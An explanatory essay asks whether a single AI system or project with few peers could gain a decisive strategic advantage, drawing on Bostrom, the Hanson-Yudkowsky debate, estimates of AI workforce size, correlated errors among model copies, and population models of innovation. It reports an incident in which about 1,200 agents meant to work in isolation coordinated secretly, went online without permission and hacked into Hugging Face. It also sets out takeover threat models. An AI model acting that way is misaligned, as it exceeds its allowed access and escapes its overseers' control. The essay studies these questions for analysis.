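# Could a single AI mind gain a decisive advantage if it had few peers?

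## The question and the argument for a lone winner

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day match or exceed human ability in most intellectual work. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about how the first such system would change the balance of power. Some expect it to outgrow all people and all other machines. Others expect it to be very important but to remain one participant among many, as earlier inventions and their inventors did.

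Suppose that one company builds an AI that does research, engineering and negotiation as well as very good human professionals, and that for the next year nobody else has anything close. By the end of that year the company might control the world, or it might be a rich company with one more capable worker. Having few peers helps the AI because nobody at its level can restrain it or compete with it. But it also limits the AI, because it has few equals to borrow ideas from, and human progress has depended heavily on such borrowing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes part of the speed-up in growth after the adoption of farming to larger populations having more ideas and denser populations spreading them more readily.

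### What the terms mean

Human-level AI matches people in general intelligence. Bostrom describes it as having common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. In practice the match is rough, because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Superintelligence means intellectual ability far beyond that of the best humans in nearly every field.

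A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. It is fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or more, though writers draw the line in different places. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, for example, treats anything from months to years as slow. One possible cause of a takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems improving their successors. A takeoff could also happen without one, if human researchers kept doing most of the work.

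Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the chapter of his book on the subject, stresses that having such an advantage is separate from using it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. A group with a terrible enough weapon, for example, could wreck the world without being able to rule it.

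*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a narrower test. An actor passes if it can alone stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has, while continuing its own development, and if it could plausibly find the political will to do so. The reasoning is that such an actor will eventually dominate, even if it conquers nobody at first. The clause about will is more contentious, because it makes the same weapon decisive for a terrorist group but useless to a democracy that would never fire it.

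If the holder uses its advantage, the result may be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control major features of its territory, such as taxation. The agency could be an AI, a dictator or a democratic world republic, and it could leave its inhabitants free to pursue quite different goals. A singleton could also form without anyone winning a race, since countries could in principle agree to create one. An outcome is unipolar when one actor holds decisive power and multipolar when several do.

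Influence, market leadership and a decisive strategic advantage differ greatly in scale, though people sometimes confuse them. Influence is the weakest. In 1968 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart and his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before others had them. Engelbart's ideas shaped modern computing, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, as the economist Robin Hanson recounts in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Market leadership is stronger, since it brings money and bargaining power. Google has led web search for more than two decades, but in 2024 a US federal court ruled that it had broken antitrust law to protect that lead. Google had to answer the case in court, which an actor with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to do.

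There is no real example of a decisive advantage over the whole world. The nearest candidate is the early American lead in nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s when the Soviet Union could not yet answer an atomic attack in kind and some senior American officers argued for a preventive war. The United States never started one, so nobody knows whether the advantage was decisive. One participant in the discussion under Grace's guide doubted that it was, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

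### Where the argument comes from

The worry goes back at least to the early years of the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject). The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a way this could happen.

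*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but added the condition that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

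In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit, that the process repeats. A first AI designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at designing than the one before. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term whether people still do almost all the work or AI does everything, and whether the loop fizzles out or explodes.

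Good's argument is only about machines surpassing people. If ten companies built ultraintelligent machines in the same month, human intelligence would fall behind just as Good predicted, but there would be no lone winner. To conclude that there would be one, we also need a reason why the first machine would pull ahead of the second and third.

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this question in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson opened with a thought experiment about an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The company keeps nearly all its improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such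 a plan had even a tiny chance. His test case was Engelbart, who understood early that computers could improve the tools for improving computers, and who led a skilled team on that plan for years without displacing much. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

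Hanson also wrote the most compact summary of Yudkowsky's opposing case. In that summary, a machine can rewrite its own source code and redesign its hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on improving itself gets faster at it as it gets smarter. A system with a faster growth rate eventually overtakes every other, whatever its initial disadvantage, so a single computer might within days go from below human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that Yudkowsky preferred a different formulation, in which an AI that feeds its ideas back into its own ability to have ideas will follow a flat curve if it starts below some threshold and an explosive one if it starts above it.

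In a live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over a question of degree. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Hanson opposed it, and in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) he called it quite unlikely that one team could find a design innovation powerful enough to take it from tiny to world domination in a few weeks. But his view of history allows for lone winners. In the 2008 exchange, he noted that the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated all trace of any other.

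Bostrom's 2014 book introduced the terms now used in the debate and argued that the outcome depends on the speed of takeoff. In Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in capability over everyone else grows large enough, and a faster takeoff widens that lead. Grace's guide also includes the objection that new technologies usually spread through the whole world before a small group can do much with them. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Anyone who expects a lone winner therefore has to show why AI would differ from most technologies.

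### Four premises

The argument for a lone winner can be read as an answer to that demand. It makes four claims about what sets AI apart.

1. *One system can do the innovative work of many minds.* Invention normally takes a crowd. The AI would have to replace the crowd, whether by thinking faster, by thinking better or by running a great many copies of itself. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, put much of the weight on better thinking. Four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, he wrote, and a thousand scientists who have read all of a field's papers between them are not like one mind that has read them all and can connect their contents directly. A sceptic can answer that most useful discoveries come from many people trying different things in different places, and that no amount of cleverness in one place substitutes for the trying.

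2. *Its improvements speed up further improvement, so its lead grows.* Yudkowsky's comparison was with a bond. An investor who sets the interest aside as cash gets richer in a straight line, while one who buys more bonds with it gets richer at a compounding rate. A lead measured in time can then stay constant while the gap in ability widens. If capability doubles once a year, a project three months ahead is about 19 percent more capable than its follower; if capability doubles every month, the same three months make it eight times more capable. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to have this effect and lists it among the reasons for restricting the practice. The doubt is that each new idea may be harder to find than the last, in which case the loop could slow down even as the AI gets better at searching.

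3. *Rivals do not obtain its ideas in time.* The leader does not need perfect secrecy for this. It needs copying to be slower than the takeoff. Bostrom's point, in Grace's summary, is that a second project may begin its own takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior on the day the first reaches superintelligence. Against this, researchers talk and change employers, and a thief can carry off a finished AI as a set of files.

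4. *The leader can turn a large enough capability gap into power before others respond.* Cleverness has to become money, weapons, control of computers or a hold over the people who make decisions. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive technological lead could then use it to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies that its own security depends on. Yet new weapons may need factories and physical experiments that take time however good the designer is, and a state with nuclear weapons could retaliate even while it was losing.

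The conclusion depends on all four claims. If each had an even chance of being true and they were unrelated, the chance that all four are true would be about 6 percent. But the claims are related, mostly through speed. If improvement compounds within weeks, rivals have little time to copy anything and governments have little time to react, so someone who accepts a very fast takeoff should find the claims about copying and response easier to accept too. Someone who expects the takeoff to last a decade has reason to doubt all four. The combined probability could therefore be well above 6 percent, and as high as 50 percent if each claim has an even chance.

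The argument also assumes that "the leader" is a single agent with one purpose, which Grace points out can be false. The copies of a single AI might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners would use different copies for their own ends. She regards that as the usual outcome for a new technology.

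## What counts as one mind, and who counts as a peer

The copies of an AI can count as one mind or as millions, depending on what "a single AI" means. The phrase has at least three meanings, and a system with few peers under one meaning can have many under another. A peer here is a mind close enough in capability to that system to check it, copy it or compete with it.

### Instances, models and projects

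The smallest unit is the instance, one running copy of a model with its own conversation or task. All instances of a model have the same weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, so they are about equally capable. An instance therefore usually has peers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the heaviest users of the company's coding agent, Codex, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, which requires several agents working at the same time.

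The second unit is the model, meaning all its instances together. A model has few peers if nobody else has trained one of similar ability, however many copies of it are running. The third is the project, which is a company, state or coalition that develops AI under one direction. It may have several models, as well as staff, computers and money, and its peers are other projects. The argument for a lone winner is mostly about projects, since they have the chips and the secrets. But the fear that an AI will take power for itself is about instances that work together, with or without their owner's consent.

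Instances can work together even when their owner has tried to keep them apart. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents acted more like a team, coordinating over a makeshift message board, getting onto the internet without permission and hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

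Researchers also disagree about whether intelligence belongs only to individuals or also to groups. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out that most tests of AI treat it as a property of one system working alone. Bostrom, by contrast, counts firms, gossip networks, academic communities and even humankind as ways of increasing intelligence, and he thinks machines should be compared with humanity's combined ability as well as with one person's. By that standard, an AI more intelligent than any individual professor might still have a peer in the university as a whole.

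*Superintelligence 5*, an earlier part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms he thinks superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence, such as a well-run research institute staffed by a million human-level AIs, consists of many smaller intellects. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can follow a legal argument and dogs cannot.

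A single instance could be superintelligent through speed or quality, while collective superintelligence requires many instances. The difference matters when a task is hard to split. According to the guide, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide suggests that a fast mind could do nearly anything a comparable collective could. It might fall short on work that benefits from varied knowledge and approaches, though it could try several approaches in turn. Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. If so, the differences between them matter most early on, when a leader would have to pull ahead.

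### How many workers one developer could run

A developer with one good model also has a workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The division is then simple:

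10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The estimate comes to 20 million AI researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for their figure for tokens per researcher-day being about ten times too high or too low, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that an AI with expert-level research ability would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If it needed a hundred times as much, the same computers would support 200,000 researchers. The calculation also gives all of the computing power to research, though OpenAI now needs much of it for customers.

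The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of the uncertainty is about how much AI output equals a day of human work. A person thinks through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so if an AI's token is as useful as a person's, OpenAI could deploy about 80 million workers. Comparing people and AI on software tasks that both have done gives a lower figure, between 2.4 million and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000.

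These figures are very loose, but even the lowest is about ten times the number of people who work at the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at around 10,000. But Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do. Most jobs also include other tasks, so nobody could have replaced 7 million employees with AI in 2025.

### Why copies are not independent minds

A workforce of 20 million copies of one model can do a huge amount of work, but it doesn't provide 20 million independent opinions. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported on a crowd at a fair who had guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but the median was within 0.8 percent of the truth because high guesses offset low ones. Copies of one model have the same parameters and training, so they tend to err in the same direction.

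Statisticians have a standard way to correct for this. Suppose that n judgements are equally reliable, each with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ (rho). A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they are identical. The average of all n judgements then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent judgements has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judgements that the group is worth:

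effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. For a million copies with a ρ of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000,000 divided by 100,000.9, or just under 10. The first hundred copies alone have an effective number of about 9.2, so the other 999,900 add less than 1 in total.

For real copies, the correlation can be much higher than 0.1. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. On mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, the correlation between copies averaged 0.78, and a team of 30 was equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.5 independent members. When copies of a model voted on grade-school mathematics problems, going from two voters to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. On tasks that asked for rough numerical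 estimates, 87 percent of the squared error came from biases shared by all copies of a model, which averaging cannot remove.

Those numbers probably overstate the problem for the best current systems. None of the models had more than 20 billion parameters (a measure of size), and they were told to answer first and explain afterwards. Two reasoned before answering anyway. Copies of those two were less correlated, at 0.66 against 0.81 for the rest, and going from one copy to 30 voters raised the two models' accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points.

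The formula also applies only to pooled judgement, where many minds answer the same question and someone combines the answers, and not to labour that can be divided. A million copies can each translate a different page, although if the model misunderstands an idiom, they will mistranslate it wherever it appears. Searching for a solution falls in between. On the grade-school problems, the chance that at least one copy was right rose from 34 percent with one copy to 54 percent with 30. Anyone with a reliable way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs, could benefit from the extra attempts.

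The economist Phil Trammell (2026) applies the same idea to scientific genius in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He writes that even if every instance of a model were as clever as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein never accepted that chance is fundamental to the theory, and Bohr defended the idea against him for decades. A hundred Einsteins would presumably all have had the same doubts.

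Trammell, whose main subject is a limit on how much research can usefully run in parallel, thinks this weakness is temporary because artificial networks are much easier to alter than brains. Developers could train copies further on different material, or let them learn from different experience, until a team of AIs was more varied than a human team of the same size.

Making copies of one model differ seems feasible, but only some kinds of variety help. Fortuna and Bertalanič made one model's answers more random, which lowered the correlation between copies and raised the chance that at least one was right. The majority answer got no better, because the additional answers were spread over many different mistakes. Differences in training helped more. When they combined five models from different developers, the group's numerical estimates had 26 percent less error than the average model's and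 were also more accurate than the best model's. But on questions with a definite answer, the group did worse than its best model.

Having several companies doesn't guarantee variety either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related in meaning. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Errors might be less correlated in open-ended research than in these classification tasks, but a world with nine leading models could still have far fewer than nine independent views.

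### Debate inside one model

An AI that lacks outside critics might be able to act as its own critic. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI then read the chains of thought and counted four features of conversation: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations.

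The reasoning models' text read much more like a discussion. Question-and-answer sequences were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. In one chemistry problem, the AI judge identified five distinct voices, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. The team tested the judge's counts on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and they correlated strongly with the true number of speakers.

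The team also tested whether conversational style causes good answers or only correlates with them. Inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and turned it up while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, but fell to 23.8 percent when they turned the pattern down instead. Turning it up also made the model check its work and abandon failing approaches more often.

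In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle. They rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format, but it began to question itself and set perspectives against each other. They also gave some models preliminary training on worked solutions written as dialogues, and others on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. One model that started with dialogues later reached 40 percent accuracy, while its counterpart that started with monologues levelled off at about 18 percent.

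This is good evidence that imitating a debate can help a model reason, but weaker evidence that the imitation can replace other minds. The interventions used small models and mostly one type of puzzle. Kim and colleagues compared models that debated internally to models that did not, but they did not compare internal debate to criticism from a separate mind with different knowledge.

Peers catch one another's mistakes, and internal debate seems to provide much of the same benefit. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose by 26.5 points with one companion and by 26.6 points with 29. They attribute much of the gain to the chance to reason before settling on an answer, but they did not test revision without companions. If they are right, the first companion helped mainly by prompting the model to reconsider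 its answer, which a model can also do alone.

Peers also have information and errors of their own, unlike the voices in the internal debate. Those voices all draw on the same weights, so none can add an experimental result that the model was never given, and all may repeat the same falsehood. Longer reasoning does not necessarily help. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Reasoning may therefore make one model's repeated attempts less alike, as with the two reasoning models above, but still lead different models to make more of the same mistakes.

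Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), two of whom worked on the experiments with Kim, extend the idea in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They describe a reasoning model as a community in conversation and expect any intelligence explosion to involve a society of many minds. They add that an agent can already split into copies, give each copy part of the problem and recombine the results, so the number of minds at work may change from minute to minute.

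Unlike a rival company, however, the voices in one model's chain of thought cannot refuse to cooperate, hire away staff or warn a government. To the extent that internal debate works, it therefore gives a leader some of the help that peers provide without any of the restraint.

### Three hard cases

Suppose two companies run the same open model, one whose weights anyone can download. They are separate projects and full peers as competitors, and the one with more chips can run more copies. But they are poor checks on each other's reasoning, since a false belief in the weights will mislead both. Using different models would help less than one might expect. In Kohli's test, two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. So competition among many companies can prevent one from dominating, yet they can all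 overlook an error that their systems share.

Suppose a company runs two instances of a model for a year, one in a drug laboratory and one in a bank, and each keeps its own memories. They are two sources of information, because each has information the other lacks. But they probably count as much less than two independent judges, because the same weights interpret both sets of memories. Kohli found that rewording the instructions or adding randomness hardly changed the number of effective votes, but did not test a year of separate experience, which is a much bigger difference. The company could also end the separation at any time by letting the instances read each other's records. If it instead kept training each instance on its own experience, their weights would diverge, and at some point it would be natural to call them two models. There is no sharp line, but the company could track the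 change by giving both the same questions and measuring how often both get the same question wrong.

People are the hardest case. If an AI is human-level in the ordinary sense, billions of humans are roughly its equals, and it has few peers only if we leave them out. For some purposes there are reasons to do so, since people cannot copy themselves and may be too slow to follow a machine that works day and night in thousands of instances. For judgement, though, they could be better peers than the AI's own copies. Kohli estimates that ten people count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, while nine models judging the same kinds of items count as 2.2 to 2.5. The figure for people is approximate because it treats them as interchangeable. People can also use AI themselves, including weaker models that the leading AI does not control, and having a thousand agents would make a person harder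 to outpace.

Humans would stop being an AI's peers at different times in different activities. Chan and colleagues argue that states, companies and the parts of a government can restrain one another only while none is far ahead of the others in both planning and acting. People might lose the ability to compete with an AI long before they lose the ability to check its work, because checking is often easier than doing. An engineer who could not have designed a chip can still test whether it works. But it is much harder to tell whether a thousand-page plan for the economy is sound, or whether the AI that wrote it left something out.

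## How the number of minds changes the pace of discovery

An AI with few peers would have few other minds to learn from, which could slow it down. Economists have long argued that technology improves faster when more people work on it. They reason that ideas are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Everyone can use the same bread recipe, though a loaf is gone once someone eats it. Inventing a better plough takes the same work whether ten farmers or ten million will use it. A larger population should have more inventors, and each invention can help more people.

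### Populations cut off from one another

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) turns this reasoning into a model of human history with two main assumptions. The first is that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. The second is that for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because populations grew until food ran short. Together, these assumptions imply that larger populations grow faster in percentage terms.

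Kremer's figures roughly fit the pattern that larger populations grow faster. World population was about 170 million in the year 1 and grew by about 0.06 percent a year over the next two centuries. It was 545 million in 1650, growing by 0.23 percent a year, and 2.5 billion in 1950, growing by 1.8 percent. The pattern broke down after the 1960s, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes, since richer people tend to have fewer children.

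Those figures cannot show that having more people leads to more inventions, because inventions such as farming also let more people survive. A better test would use groups that started with similar technology and then lost contact. Kremer found such a case at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, when rising seas flooded the land bridges between continents. This nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If population matters, the largest region should have advanced furthest by about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

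The larger regions did have more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, then mainland Australia and then Tasmania. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of that exact order would be 1 in 24. Flinders Island, a fifth region near Tasmania, has only about 680 square kilometres of land, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

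Kremer also fitted the model to the Old World's population density and used it to predict the others:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only four regions. Larger regions also tend to have more kinds of crops and animals, which could produce the same order even if population had no effect. The density estimates do not clearly separate Tasmania from mainland Australia, and without that comparison the odds of getting the ranking by chance rise to 1 in 12. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density.

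Contact with other minds may matter more for an AI than the number of its peers. Kremer points out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technology invented all over the world. So the relevant population is everyone whose ideas reach a society. An AI that has read most of what people have published, and keeps reading, benefits from the work of billions of minds even if none is its equal. It would be in the position of Flinders Island only if people stopped publishing, or if it got so far ahead that their work no longer helped.

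### The research equation

Kremer's simplest model assumes that doubling the number of people doubles the rate of progress, and that progress never gets harder. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation that drops the second assumption. A common version drops both:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ is their productivity, which depends on things like education and institutions. λ measures how strongly the pace of discovery responds to more researchers working at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. In Kremer's simplest model, λ is 1 and β is 0.

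If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, and doubling the pace takes about 2.5 times as many researchers. One reason λ might be below 1 is that researchers duplicate one another's work.

The difference grows with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers is 2,000 times Epoch AI's figure of about 10,000 people at the leading AI companies. If the AIs were as good as those people and the equation still held at that scale, progress would be 2,000 times faster with a λ of 1 and about 300 times faster with a λ of 0.75.

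A low λ reduces the advantage of a large workforce, so having a small one is less of a handicap. Suppose a project has a tenth as many researchers as the rest of the world, all equally good and starting from the same knowledge. It would make discoveries at 10 percent of the rest of the world's pace if λ is 1, 18 percent if λ is 0.75, and 32 percent if λ is 0.5. So if large groups of researchers mostly hinder one another, having few peers would slow an AI less.

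β works against everyone. If it is 1, then each time technology doubles, the same researchers can achieve only half the previous growth rate. Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. If that number grows by n percent a year, technology eventually grows by λn/β percent a year. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, which also determines whether progress accelerates or fades once AI does all the research.

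### Steady progress has needed more and more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is above zero. Its clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

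In the 2017 working paper that became this article, Bloom and colleagues made the same comparison for the whole US economy. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. Effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had fallen by almost half, so growth per unit of effort had fallen by a factor of about 41. They found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and for the treatment of cancer and heart disease, as well as declines at more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample.

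This result depends partly on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises productivity by a constant percentage, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But a lone winner would need exponential growth, and its progress would tend to slow if its research workforce stopped growing, however good its early discoveries were.

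We can infer the ratio of λ to β from these figures more easily than either value alone. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so the equation requires λ to be about five times β. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.2 would fit, and so would a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose 2,000-fold, progress would initially become 2,000 times faster with a λ of 1 and only about 45 times faster with a λ of 0.5.

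Progress may also get harder because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* (André and Baumard, 2020) illustrates this with a short story by Dino Buzzati, in which workers keep building the Eiffel Tower higher until climbing up and down takes the whole working day and nobody has time to build. In the paper's model, population size has little effect on how much knowledge accumulates, because extra people cannot extend knowledge if they never get past what is already known. Knowledge that makes people more productive does help, just as a lift would have helped the workers.

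This obstacle should be much smaller for AI. Every human scientist has to learn a field's existing knowledge separately, but a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies that already have that knowledge.

### How a small population might lose skills

In the research equation, technology can stagnate but never decline. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that a small population can also lose skills it once had. His main example is Tasmania, which people probably reached on foot from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut it off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and its people remained isolated until Europeans arrived.

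By then, Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing spears with several prongs, and canoes of sewn bark. Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from about 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, though stone tools improved a little.

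Some archaeologists have argued that the missing tools were not worth making in Tasmania's climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, used nets, barbed spears and bone-tipped arrows. Making one of those arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. The Fuegians had at least twice as many people as Tasmania and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

Henrich's explanation is that people learn difficult skills by copying, and copying usually makes them worse. Suppose that everyone tries to imitate the most skilled net-maker. Most end up making worse nets, but a few make better ones through luck or experiment, and the next generation imitates the best of those. Average skill then changes in each generation by

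−α + s(ε + ln N)

where α (alpha) is the typical loss in copying, s is how much the copies vary, and ε (epsilon) is a mathematical constant of about 0.577. Henrich writes s as β, which already has another meaning in the research equation. N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The first term pulls skill down. The second pushes it up, because the best of many attempts is likely to be better than the best of a few. But the advantage of numbers grows slowly, since each doubling of N adds only about 0.69s.

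Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain a skill:

critical population = e^(α/s − ε)

The critical population is about 616 for a skill whose α is seven times s, and about 1,670 for one whose α is eight times s. Tasmania had an estimated 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. Henrich assumes that men and women did different work, and excludes children and perhaps older people, who were unlikely to take up new practices. That leaves 800 to 1,000 learners for a typical skill, enough to maintain the easier skill but not the harder one. The model can therefore explain how Tasmanians improved their stone tools while losing other tools.

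### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and this account of Tasmania in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They argue that archaeologists have firm evidence of Tasmanians giving up only one type of artefact, the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. Henrich had allowed that Tasmanians might never have developed some of the missing tools. But if the only proven loss was an easy skill, that loss does not support a model in which the hardest skills disappear first.

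Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies learn by copying the best performer. Anthropologists often find that children learn mainly from their parents, and in simulations where they learn only from parents, population size makes no difference. Henrich had considered a mixture of the two, in which people copy the best performer only some of the time. Skills then change more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. So the model still works when people learn a lot from their parents, provided they also pick out and copy the best performer. People might also make up for poor teaching by practising more, which the model leaves out.

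Comparisons between societies give mixed results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) found that islands with small populations had simpler tools for fishing and gathering seafood around the time of early European contact. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more varied and complex tools among 40 farming and herding groups. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two supported population size. Most of the others found that tools were more complex where the environment was riskier. Neither of the two supporting studies accounted for specialisation. Large societies can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who may make better tools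 because they practise more rather than because they have more people to imitate.

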